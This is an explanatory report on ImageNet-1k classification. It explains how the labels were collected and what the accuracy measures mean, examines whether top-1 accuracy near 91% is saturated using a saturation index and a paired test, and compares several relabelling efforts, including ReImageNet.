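# ImageNet accuracy near its ceiling and the case for testing robustness to distribution shift

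## What does ImageNet accuracy measure, and what is a distribution shift?

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and chooses a label for what it shows from a fixed list. The full collection holds more than 14 million pictures in almost 22,000 categories, but "ImageNet" usually refers to a subset called ImageNet-1k, as it does in this report. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes range from red fox and stingray to water bottle, velvet and restaurant, and they include 120 dog breeds.

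Accuracy on ImageNet's validation images has been the main measure of progress in image classification for more than a decade. The best scores have stayed near 91% for several years, so researchers also ask how much of that accuracy a model keeps on images that differ from those in ImageNet.

### The task and the score

Each ImageNet image has exactly one label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's top-ranked class matches that label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five top-ranked classes.

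Top-5 accuracy is lenient for a practical reason. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much, so the organisers labelled one object per picture. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a photograph that shows a strawberry and an apple but carries only the label "strawberry". Nothing in the picture indicates which fruit was labelled, and with five guesses a model can name both. The drawback is that top-5 accuracy is also lenient on pictures with a single object. A model can guess four wrong breeds for a photograph of one terrier and still be counted correct if its fifth guess is right.

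Top-1 and top-5 accuracy can be far apart. The best ImageNet model that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) had a top-5 accuracy of 96% and a top-1 accuracy of 83%. The 91% above is top-1 accuracy on the unmodified validation images, which robustness researchers usually call clean accuracy.

### How the validation set became the test set

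Developers usually tune a model on validation images and then report its score on test images they didn't use for tuning. To support this, ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret. A team that wanted a test score had to send its predictions to a server, at most twice a week. The labels of the 50,000 validation images were public, and teams could use those images without limit.

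According to Recht and colleagues, most publications report accuracy on the validation set, and researchers commonly use the same images to develop new architectures and choose training settings. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still uses the validation images as its test set, because the real test labels are not public, but it sets aside 50,000 training images for tuning so that the tuning does not influence the reported score. Without that precaution, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns, design choices made on the validation images spoil them as a measure of generalisation, which means performance on pictures that had no influence on the model. Checking whether this has happened requires new photographs, so Recht and colleagues collected 10,000.

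### How the images got their labels

The organisers took their classes from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They chose 1,000 classes so that none is a subtype of another.

The ImageNet team queried several image search engines for each class, using its WordNet synonyms. To get more results, they added a word from the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Even within ImageNet, the training and validation images have slightly different origins. The training images come from several search engines, while the validation images come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

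Search results include many wrong pictures, so people had to check them. The organisers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to its Wikipedia page and a grid of candidate pictures, and ticked every picture that contained an object of that class. Workers were told to tick a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene contained clutter or other objects. Several workers judged each picture, and it entered the dataset only with a "convincing majority" of votes. The majority required depended on the class. Russakovsky and colleagues note that a picture of a Burmese cat might need five workers for a good consensus, and a picture of a cat far fewer. To set the required majority for each class, the organisers had at least ten workers vote on an initial sample of its pictures.

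Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers only confirmed or rejected a label taken from the search query, without knowing what the other 999 classes were. Someone who sees a Staffordshire bull terrier under the heading "American Staffordshire terrier" will reasonably accept it, especially if they do not know that ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. Pictures with several objects have a similar problem. Workers will accept a photograph of a desk with a computer on it whether they are looking for a desk or a desktop computer, so its label depends on which search found it. The organisers found only 5 errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand, but later studies have found many more wrong labels in the validation set.

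Such votes also give a rough measure of how clear a picture is. Recht and colleagues define an image's selection frequency as the share of workers who say it contains a given class. If eight of ten workers select a picture for "goldfish", its selection frequency for that class is 0.8. Well-known, clearly defined classes score high. Pictures of African elephants, for example, mostly score between 0.8 and 1.0. The class "nail" scores much lower because it refers to the metal fastener, but many workers took it to mean fingernails.

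Selection frequency depends on the workers as well as the picture. Recht and colleagues measured an average of 0.71 for the original validation images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used the same task but screened their workers and changed the mix of pictures in each grid, and got an average of 0.85. Using few workers also adds noise. If three quarters of all workers would accept a picture, a group of ten will often give 0.6 or 0.9 by chance. Selection frequencies are therefore estimates, and comparisons between images are safest when they come from the same experiment.

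### AlexNet

ImageNet became the field's standard benchmark through an annual competition that began in 2010. The early winners fed hand-designed descriptions of edges, textures and colours into a statistical classifier, and the best top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters that learned directly from the pixels. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The next competition drew 24 teams, more than the previous three combined, and the vast majority used similar deep networks. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for deep learning in computer vision, though not the origin of the ideas. By 2017 the winning top-5 error was 2.25%, below the 5% or so that *Introduction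 to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification contest. Researchers kept using the validation set, where top-1 accuracy still had room to improve. It was 56.5% for AlexNet and 83% for the best models of 2018.

### What a distribution shift is

A validation score is useful because it estimates the model's accuracy on the much larger supply of labeled pictures from which the 50,000 validation images were sampled. The estimate is fairly precise. At an accuracy of 90%, the sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point in either direction.

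ImageNet consists of photographs that people had put on Flickr by about 2012, that turned up in a search for a class name, and that most of a group of paid workers then accepted as showing that class. A model's score of 91% on such pictures doesn't establish how well it will do on frames from a warehouse camera.

Some notation makes this exact. Let x be an image and y its class. P(x) describes which images occur and how often. P(y|x) is the probability that the correct label is y, given the image x. Multiplied together they give the full distribution of labelled images:

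P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

A distribution shift is a difference in P(x, y) between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on.

Covariate shift occurs when P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for its own robustness test. Mobile phones show how this shift can arise. ImageNet's pictures of them date from around 2010, and phones have changed a great deal since. A recent photograph shows an object that was rare or absent in the training images, so P(x) is different, but people would still call it a phone.

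P(y|x) can also change. If new labellers have to name the largest object in each picture, the photograph of the desk and the computer may get a different label even though the image is the same. A model can lose accuracy on such a test without getting worse at recognising desks. Class frequencies can change too. The validation set has exactly 50 images per class, while an office camera will record many water bottles and no stingrays, which changes the best guess for a blurry picture.

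Robustness tests mostly aim for covariate shift, because a fall in accuracy can then be attributed to the model rather than the labels, but they achieve it only approximately. Recht and colleagues followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could, but concluded that exact replication was impossible because the judgements depend on who the workers are, what they are paid and how the task looks on screen, and because many ImageNet classes have no exact definition.

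### Natural and synthetic shifts

Researchers make a synthetic shift by altering existing images with a computer. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, a 2019 test set that adds noise, blur, artificial weather such as snow, and digital artefacts to the validation images, each at five strengths. A natural shift comes from unedited images collected differently. The 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected are a mild example. They come from Flickr, like the originals, but mostly from the year after ImageNet's collection ended. Accuracy on either sort of test set is called shifted accuracy, as opposed to clean accuracy.

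With a synthetic shift, researchers know exactly what they changed, can adjust its strength, and can compare each altered picture with the original. But few cameras produce the exact patterns that the software does. Natural shifts are closer to the conditions in which a model will be used, but when accuracy drops, it is hard to say why. Recht and colleagues note that it is unclear which properties of the new images in their own test set cause the errors.

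A test set is also never shifted in itself, only relative to some training data. Blurred pictures are unfamiliar to a model that learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. They are nothing new to a model that learned from a huge unfiltered scrape of the web, where Li and colleagues easily found images with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression damage as in ImageNet-C. So it matters what sort of model is under test:

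- A supervised model learns from labelled examples of the classes it will later have to recognise, which here means the ImageNet training images.
- A zero-shot model receives the names of the classes in words and picks the one that fits the picture best, without having trained on labelled examples from the benchmark; CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example.
- A web-scale model has trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web.

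These descriptions overlap. CLIP is both zero-shot and web-scale, and many of the models that Li and colleagues tested are both web-scale and supervised, because they trained first on web data and then on ImageNet's labelled images.

### Attacks and unknown objects

Robustness to distribution shift is different from resistance to attack. An attacker starts from a particular model and searches for a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to people, that makes the model's answer wrong. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. The change has to be finely tuned, because random changes of a similar size cause far fewer errors. Distribution shifts such as snow or photos from unfamiliar phones involve no opponent. Researchers studying these shifts measure how often a model errs on average, while those studying attacks measure the worst case.

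Training a model to withstand small malicious changes to images need not help it handle distribution shift. Recht and colleagues tested an existing model trained this way on new photographs for CIFAR-10, an older benchmark with ten classes. Its accuracy was almost exactly what one would expect of an ordinary model with the same score on the original images, so the special training had no visible benefit. This result covers only one model and one kind of defence, and the researchers call it a first data point.

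Robustness to distribution shift is also commonly confused with the detection of unknown objects. ImageNet has no class for giraffes, but a standard classifier will assign a photograph of a giraffe to one of its 1,000 classes because it has no "none of these" output. A separate line of research tries to make models flag such pictures. In a robustness test, every picture belongs to a known class, and the model should still identify that class. Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for both problems. In the title of the LAION-C paper, it refers to familiar classes under strange distortions, while in papers on detection it usually refers to objects from unknown classes.

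## Has accuracy on ImageNet reached its ceiling?

Top-1 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set rose by about 34 percentage points between 2012 and 2020, but the best well-documented score has risen by less than one point since. This slowdown suggests a ceiling, although one pair of researchers has reported much higher scores, and the set's 50,000 images are enough to detect quite small differences between models.

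### The record scores

The table follows some of the models that led the field, along with the images each one learned from besides ImageNet's own 1.28 million.

| Year | Model | Top-1 accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | none |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.6% | none |
| 2015 | ResNet-101 | 77.4% | none |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | up to 300 million, unlabelled |
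| 2020 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | up to 300 million, unlabelled |
| 2021 | CoAtNet | 90.9% | about 3 billion, labelled |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | about 3 billion labelled, plus captioned web images |
| 2023 | BASIC-L, trained with Lion | 91.1% | billions, labelled and captioned |

The first three scores come from *MAPS* (2026), which lists them for the versions in TorchVision, a free software library. They differ somewhat from the original papers' figures. The Noisy Student score comes from OpenCodePapers, an archived leaderboard, and the next three come from *CoCa* (2022).

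Until 2018, when the best models reached about 83% accuracy, the gains came mostly from better networks trained on the same images. Design mattered more than size. EfficientNet-B0, with 5.3 million parameters, beats the older VGG-16, with 138 million, by six points. From 2019, the leading models also used more data. Noisy Student and Meta Pseudo Labels trained one network on labels that another had predicted for unlabelled photographs. Later teams first trained a network on a huge outside collection (pretraining), then continued training it on ImageNet's labelled images (fine-tuning).

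CoCa shows how much effort the last few tenths of a point took. Google's researchers pretrained the 2.1-billion-parameter model for about five days on 2,048 specialised chips. They used JFT-3B, the company's private collection of labelled images, and ALIGN, a set of web images with accompanying text. They removed 3.6 million images that were too similar to those in their test sets, so that the model could not rely on memorised answers. CoCa scored 90.6% when they trained only a small classifier on top of the unchanged pretrained image network, and 91.0% when they fine-tuned the whole image network.

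Nine months later, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) passed that by a tenth of a point, or 50 images, in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They used an automated search over small programs to find Lion, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training). BASIC-L, an existing model, scored 90.9% with its previous optimizer and 91.1% with Lion. Codesota's leaderboard, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), updated in May 2026, still has CoCa in first place.

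In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured 91.33% for a model called EVA-02, using the original labels. This score is not comparable with the others because it covers only 48,114 validation images. They left out 1,886 that, by their own relabelling, show no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Codesota lists 90.06% for the large version of EVA-02 on the usual test.

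### The higher figures for OmniVec

*OmniVec* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2023) reports 92.4% accuracy on ImageNet. OmniVec is a single network that handles photographs, video, audio, text, depth maps and 3D shapes, based on the idea that learning from one kind of data helps with the others. Before fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 88.6%, while a conventional image network of similar size reached 89.1% in the same comparison. The follow-up, *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2024), reports 89.3% before fine-tuning and 93.6% after.

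OmniVec's reported improvement of 1.3 points over BASIC-L would be the largest since 2020, and it was achieved with public datasets far smaller than the collections behind CoCa. That is possible, but there are reasons for caution. The OmniVec paper contradicts itself on other benchmarks. On Places-365, a test of scene recognition, the score is 61.6% in the text and 63.5% in the table. On Kinetics-400, a video test, it is 91.9% in the text and 91.1% in the table. OpenCodePapers has no link to code for OmniVec2 and ranks it by the lower score of 89.3%.

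The safer figure for the record accuracy is therefore 91.1%. If the OmniVec scores are right, 91% was never a ceiling, and there must be another reason accuracy stayed near it for so long.

### Saturation and stagnation

Researchers often call a benchmark saturated without defining the term. Some mean that models have reached human level, others that scores have stopped rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for saturation. The top models' scores must be so close that the differences could be due to chance, and they must be near the highest score the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated but is not saturated.

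The distinction matters because stagnation can end. Models may have similarly low scores because they share a weakness, and a new kind of model may then score higher. The test may also be at fault. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark on which some automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Saturation, by contrast, can be good news, because if the best models have all reached the top of a sound benchmark, they have mastered the task.

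This definition does not depend on human performance. Models can exceed human accuracy and still differ measurably from one another, in which case the benchmark is still useful for comparing them.

The second condition is harder to check for ImageNet because wrong labels put the highest sensible score somewhere below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues avoid this problem by using the best score so far as the ceiling. This is practical, but it puts the top models near the ceiling by definition, so their index of saturation measures only how close the top scores are to each other. They acknowledge that when those scores are close together but low, "stagnation" is a better description.

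### The index, step by step

The index compares the best score, s1, with the k-th best, sk. Scores are fractions between 0 and 1, and k is normally 5. The first step estimates how much a score could vary by chance if the test had used other images of the same kind. This is its standard error:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α

Here n is the number of test images and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 1, n_eff equals n and the formula is the standard one for a percentage. With a smaller α, n_eff is less than n, as if the test had fewer images. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which replaces n with its square root.

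The second step combines the errors of the two scores into a standard error for the gap between them:

SE_Δ = √( SE(s1)² + SE(sk)² )

The third step divides the gap by this error, and the last turns the result into a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s1 − sk) / SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²)

If the gap is tiny compared with the chance variation, R is close to 0 and S is close to 1, but if the gap is several times larger than the chance variation, S is practically 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

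They calculated the index for 60 text-only language model benchmarks, and it was high or very high for 29 of them. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more test items less so. Keeping the test data secret made no clear difference. They mention ImageNet only in passing, as a benchmark on which most new models score near the ceiling, so the following calculation applies their formula to a case they did not study.

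Without OmniVec, the five best scores are 91.1% for BASIC-L with Lion, 91.0% for CoCa, 90.98% and 90.94% for two models made by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned networks, and 90.9% for CoAtNet. So s1 = 0.911 and s5 = 0.909, with n = 50,000.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of images | 224 | 50,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.7 points | 0.18 points |
| R | 0.07 | 1.1 |
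| S | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Saturation | very high | low |

The same five scores come out as very highly saturated or barely saturated, depending on the value of α. With α = 0.5, the formula treats ImageNet as a test with 224 images, and a gap of 0.2 points is meaningless on a test that small. Akhtar and colleagues chose this value because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest ones would have looked unsaturated mainly due to their size.

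That reason doesn't apply to a single benchmark. Chance variation does shrink as the number of images grows, so α = 1 is better for judging what differences ImageNet can resolve. Akhtar and colleagues compared their results at α = 0.5 and α = 1. The ranking of the 60 benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them kept the same label. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks with each other, but less reliable for labeling any single one.

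By the usual 95% standard, the top five models are statistically indistinguishable at either setting of α, even the one that gives the "low" S of 0.29. A gap is significant by that standard when R is above 1.96, which corresponds to an S below about 0.02. With α = 1, the gap would have to be 0.35 points, but it is 0.2.

If the OmniVec scores were included, the top five would range from 93.6% down to 90.98%, and S would fall to about 0.34 with α = 0.5 and to practically zero with α = 1. The claim that ImageNet is saturated therefore depends partly on excluding the two OmniVec models.

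### Comparing two models on the same images

The formula for SE_Δ makes ImageNet seem less able to distinguish between models than it is. It combines the two models' standard errors as if each model had been tested on its own random sample of images, but all models classify the same 50,000. If that sample contains many hard images, both scores fall, and most of the effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

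A paired test takes advantage of this. It ignores every image that both models get right or both get wrong, because such images contribute nothing to the gap. Let b be the share of images that only the first model gets right, and c the share that only the second gets right. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √( (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Suppose two models differ by 0.2 points, and on 4% of the images exactly one of them is right. Of those 2,000 images, the higher-scoring model gets 1,050 right and the other gets 950. If the models were equally good, each of these images would be a fair coin toss, and either model would lead by 100 or more about once in 40 trials. The formula gives a standard error of 0.09 points. The gap is 2.2 times that, so it meets the 95% standard that it failed before.

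The result depends on the assumption that exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of the images. If the models' errors were unrelated, that share would be about 16%, and the paired formula would give the same 0.18 points as the index does with α = 1. At 10%, the standard error is 0.14 points and a gap of 0.2 points is no longer clear. For a gap of 0.1 points to be clear, like the one between CoCa and BASIC-L with Lion, the share would have to be below 1.3%. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since published scores of 91.0% and 91.1% could be almost 0.2 points apart or almost equal.

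Calculating the real share requires both models' answers for every image, but leaderboards publish only the totals. Researchers who have both models on their own machines can do it in seconds.

A paired test compares two finished models. It can't show that one training method is better than another, because training involves random choices and a second run of the same method would give a slightly different score. The test also assumes that nobody used the validation images to pick the better model, although researchers commonly do.

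### Whether a gap of 0.2 points matters

A gap of 0.2 points is 100 images, while Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the original labels, or about 6,000, to be wrong. A small lead can therefore reflect how a model handles doubtful labels as easily as how well it recognises objects.

The DINOv3 models, a family of networks pretrained without labels, show a gap of this kind. *CanViT* (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of several of them. The second-largest model tested, ViT-L, scored 87.44%, and the largest, ViT-H+, scored 87.65%. On an earlier set of corrected labels, ViT-L was ahead, with 90.42% against 90.31%. The DINOv3 paper had compared the two models on the same corrected labels using its own classifiers, and ViT-H+ led by 0.1 points. The order of the two models depends on the labels and on who trained the classifier, so speed and memory are a better basis for choosing between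 them.

Large differences in ImageNet accuracy tend to predict usefulness on other tasks, but loosely. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026) adapted pretrained models to eight other image tasks using visual prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels to add to each input. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better after adaptation, but on some tasks the relationship was weak or negative. The method of adaptation could matter far more than the choice of model. On a set of flower photographs, VMamba scored 38.9% with one prompting method and almost 55 points more with another. A difference of 0.2 points on ImageNet is therefore a poor reason to prefer a model.

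Fine-tuning also appears to hide real differences between models. Lion raised BASIC-L's fine-tuned accuracy to a record, but by only 0.2 points. When Chen and colleagues tested the same model zero-shot, Lion raised its accuracy by 2.6 points, from 85.7% to 88.3%.

### What the score still separates

Most people who train image classifiers use smaller models or less data than it takes to beat 91% on ImageNet. At the lower scores their models reach, ImageNet accuracy still distinguishes good designs from mediocre ones.

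ImageNet accuracy still separates some models, most clearly small ones. *CoDAT* (2026) compares networks meant for devices such as the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Three of them have between 3.4 and 3.7 million parameters. PVTv2-B0 scores 70.5%, FastViT-T8 75.6% and EfficientFormerV2-S0 75.7%. PVTv2-B0 classifies over 2,500 fewer images correctly than either of the others, a difference that is clear without a paired test. EfficientFormerV2-S0 also uses less than half as much energy per image on the Raspberry Pi as PVTv2-B0, so its higher accuracy doesn't mean a shorter battery life. FastViT-T8 and EfficientFormerV2-S0, however, are too close to rank by accuracy alone.

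Developers still use the score this way. PyPI's *PyTorch Image Models* (2026), the release notes of a widely used model library, lists a 21-million-parameter network from December 2025 that scores 82.58% on images 512 pixels wide and 83.13% at 640 pixels. Anyone choosing between the two versions can weigh half a point of accuracy against the extra computation needed for larger images.

Models trained on ImageNet alone also have room to improve. The masked autoencoder, a 2021 method that trains a network by having it fill in hidden parts of images, reached 87.8% without outside images, according to OpenCodePapers, more than three points below the record. Among smaller networks with the same restriction, *CoCAViT* (2025) introduces one with about 11 million parameters that scores 82.7%, compared with 81.5% for TinyViT and 77.1% for EfficientViT, which are similar in size. At about 21 million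 parameters, its lead over TinyViT shrinks to half a point. These comparisons are fair tests of design because all the networks learned from the same images.

ImageNet accuracy is also useful for judging how much a model gets out of its data. *EVA* (Fang, 2023) reports 89.7% for a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 29.6 million publicly accessible images. That is 1.3 points below CoCa, which used about a hundred times as many images. For a laboratory without a private collection of billions of images, EVA's result was the more useful one.

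ImageNet accuracy can separate training methods that use the same amount of compute. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) trained a medium-sized network on captioned images from social media for 700,000 steps. Rebalancing the data so that rare concepts came up more often raised ImageNet accuracy from 65.4% to 72.7%. A different change, adding noise to the network's internal representation of each image and training it to remove that noise, raised accuracy only from 79.09% to 79.39%. The larger gain would almost certainly hold up in a second training run, but the smaller one would need several runs to confirm.

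Researchers can also compare optimizers by the computation each needs to reach a given accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that, for some networks, Lion matched the usual optimizer's ImageNet score with as little as a fifth of the pretraining computation.

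## How much of the remaining error lies in the labels?

EVA-02 is the most accurate ImageNet model in a widely used software library. Its prediction differs from the original label on about 4,170 of the 48,114 validation images that show an ImageNet class. According to the newest relabelling, between a third and two thirds of those predictions are wrong, and the rest name something that is in the picture. On well over a thousand other images, EVA-02's prediction matches an incorrect label and is counted as correct. These two kinds of scoring error nearly cancel, so its score barely changes when researchers correct the labels.

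### What can be wrong with a label

Some labels name the wrong class. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Other errors take research to find. Volkov and colleagues traced a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake is a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to a non-expert.

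Other labels are right but incomplete, because the picture shows several objects. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, which are also ImageNet classes.

Classes can also overlap or mean the same thing. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". The organisers meant to avoid classes that contain one another, but "tusker" covers any animal with tusks, which includes African elephants.

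Finally, a picture may show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that ImageNet has no class for seagulls. A photograph of a lone seagull would therefore have no correct label.

### Relabelling from 2020 to 2023

Beyer and colleagues wanted to know whether newer models were getting better at recognising objects or only at predicting ImageNet's labels. The original workers had judged one proposed label at a time, so the researchers let people compare the original label with the predictions of six varied models. Where all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without review, which left 24,889 images to check. Five crowd workers judged each candidate label, with instructions to answer yes or no only if they were 95% sure. The researchers combined the votes, giving less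 weight to workers who seemed to make more errors. For animals, which many people cannot tell apart, they counted the original label as a sixth vote.

The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers left out the other 3,163 images because no candidate label was accepted for them. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's new labels, and by that standard the original ImageNet labels score 90.0%. Two models of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, score just over 90.5%, so they predicted the workers' judgements better than the original labels did.

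As models improved, gains on the original labels also went with smaller gains on the new ones. An extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. This is partly because models had learned which object ImageNet tends to label. Pictures from the class "desktop computer" usually show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well. A classifier that recognised everything and named one object at random would match the label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. Some of this difference may come from a sensible preference for the main object, though a desktop computer is often not the most prominent thing on a desk.

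In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a model to search for errors. They estimated how many labels were wrong using the probabilities that a ResNet-50 network assigned to each class. They then flagged that many images, 5,440 in all, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeded that of the label. Five workers reviewed each flagged image. For 2,916 images, about 6% of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose only the original label.

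Experts then reviewed a sample that included unflagged images. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. That often-repeated figure includes many pictures that show both the original class and another one. The experts' percentages imply an estimate of about 9% if we count only pictures in which they did not see the original class.

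Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 models on the 1,428 images for which the workers agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. This suggests that stronger models are better at reproducing ImageNet's mistakes, but the comparison favoured networks that resemble ResNet-50, because the proposed replacement was always ResNet-50's preferred answer. On the full validation set, the corrections did not change the models' ranking.

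In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues started from 20,000 validation images for which Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues had collected several labels per image in 2020. ViT-3B, a model with three billion parameters, scored 96.3% on those labels. Five reviewers then examined all 676 of its apparent mistakes. In one case the model had labelled a yellow car "taxi", though nothing else about the car suggested it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found the same kind of car and licence plate in pictures of that city's taxis.

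About 44% of the apparent mistakes turned out to be correct, unclear or caused by a bad label. Of the 378 that remained, the reviewers called about 40% major, meaning obviously wrong to someone who knows the class definitions. Label noise can't explain errors such as the model's answer of "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough.

Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 models. Their program first removes errors caused by overlapping classes, then those in which the model named another object in the picture. It next looks for milder explanations of what is left:

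- a confusion between similar classes, based on 161 hand-made groups such as related fish or brass instruments;
- an object that ImageNet has no class for but that resembles the model's answer;
- an unusual example of the class;
- an object that often appears alongside the labelled one, such as skis in a picture of a ski mask.

The program counts any error it can't explain as a severe failure. Severe failures declined faster than top-1 accuracy rose, so models with better scores on the original labels also made fewer serious mistakes. The program is a reasonable substitute for human reviewers. Of ViT-3B's 378 errors, it left 62 unexplained and put 73% of the rest in the same category as the human panel. When several explanations fit an error, it chooses the mildest, which favours the models.

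These four projects share a weakness in that they concentrated on images where some model disagreed with the label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never looked at an image if every model gave the same wrong answer as ImageNet. Corrections found this way mostly raise models' scores and seldom remove credit for a mistake that a model shares with the label.

### ReImageNet

To avoid that problem, Volkov and colleagues created ReImageNet by having people annotate all 50,000 images from scratch. The seven annotators were trained for the task, but none was a professional expert in the subject matter. They worked on groups of related classes so that they did not have to keep 1,000 definitions in mind. Before labelling a group, they studied its pictures and wrote down what each class contained in practice. The class "ear", for example, officially means a spike of grain, but nearly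 all its pictures show corn. In such cases the team preferred to rename the class and keep the pictures.

For each image, the annotators saw up to five boxes suggested by an object detector and the 20 classes that an image-text model ranked most likely, with example images of each class. They drew a box around every object they labelled, and could indicate that they were unsure or that the image contained no ImageNet class. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

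The team had expected to write the instructions once, but had to keep revising them. At first the annotators labelled every object they could find, even zooming in on a fountain to label a sock worn by someone nearby, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight, and added tags for special cases such as toys and reflections.

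Kisel and colleagues ran an experiment on an earlier version of the set, which covered 625 classes. They took the images on which the annotators had rejected the original label and showed them to the annotators again, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o among the unnamed suggestions. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own, so even careful, trained people had evidently missed a good deal. Because of this result, the annotators are now checking the finished set again with suggestions from multimodal language models, which take images as well as text as input. The team expects only minor changes.

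These are the counts so far:

| What the annotators found | Original label right | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several ImageNet classes | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| No ImageNet class | – | 1,886 |

In total 6,036 labels are wrong, or about 12%. A third of the images (33.3%) have several valid labels and 3.8% have none.

### Why the relabellings disagree

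Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with the 2020 labels from Beyer and colleagues. Guo excluded the 2% of images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as unsure, and found 11.1% of the original labels wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% wrong under the 2020 labels. For 86% of images, the two sets of labels agree on whether the original label is right, which implies that about 6% of the original labels are wrong under both and about 20% under at least one.

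Much of the gap comes from differences in the labeling rules. The 3,163 images without any accepted label in 2020 account for about 6 of the 15.7 percentage points, and some of them may lack one only because the workers weren't 95% sure. ReImageNet's annotators also adjusted class definitions to fit the pictures, which makes more of the original labels correct. They found several classes in 33.3% of images, compared with 14.9% in 2020, and a longer list is more likely to include the original label. Other rules had the opposite effect, because in 2020 the original label counted as a vote on animal pictures and about half of all labels were not reviewed, so some errors remained that ReImageNet corrects.

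The choice of relabelling can matter more than the choice of model. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 with several of them, including one that Tsipras and colleagues made for 10,000 images:

| Labels | Images scored | Original label wrong | EVA-02's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues, 2020 | 19,549 | 2.3% | 96.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | 46,837 | 9.7% | 91.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, 2020 | 9,684 | 15.3% | 84.7% |
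| ReImageNet, 2026 | 48,114 | 8.6% | 91.4% |

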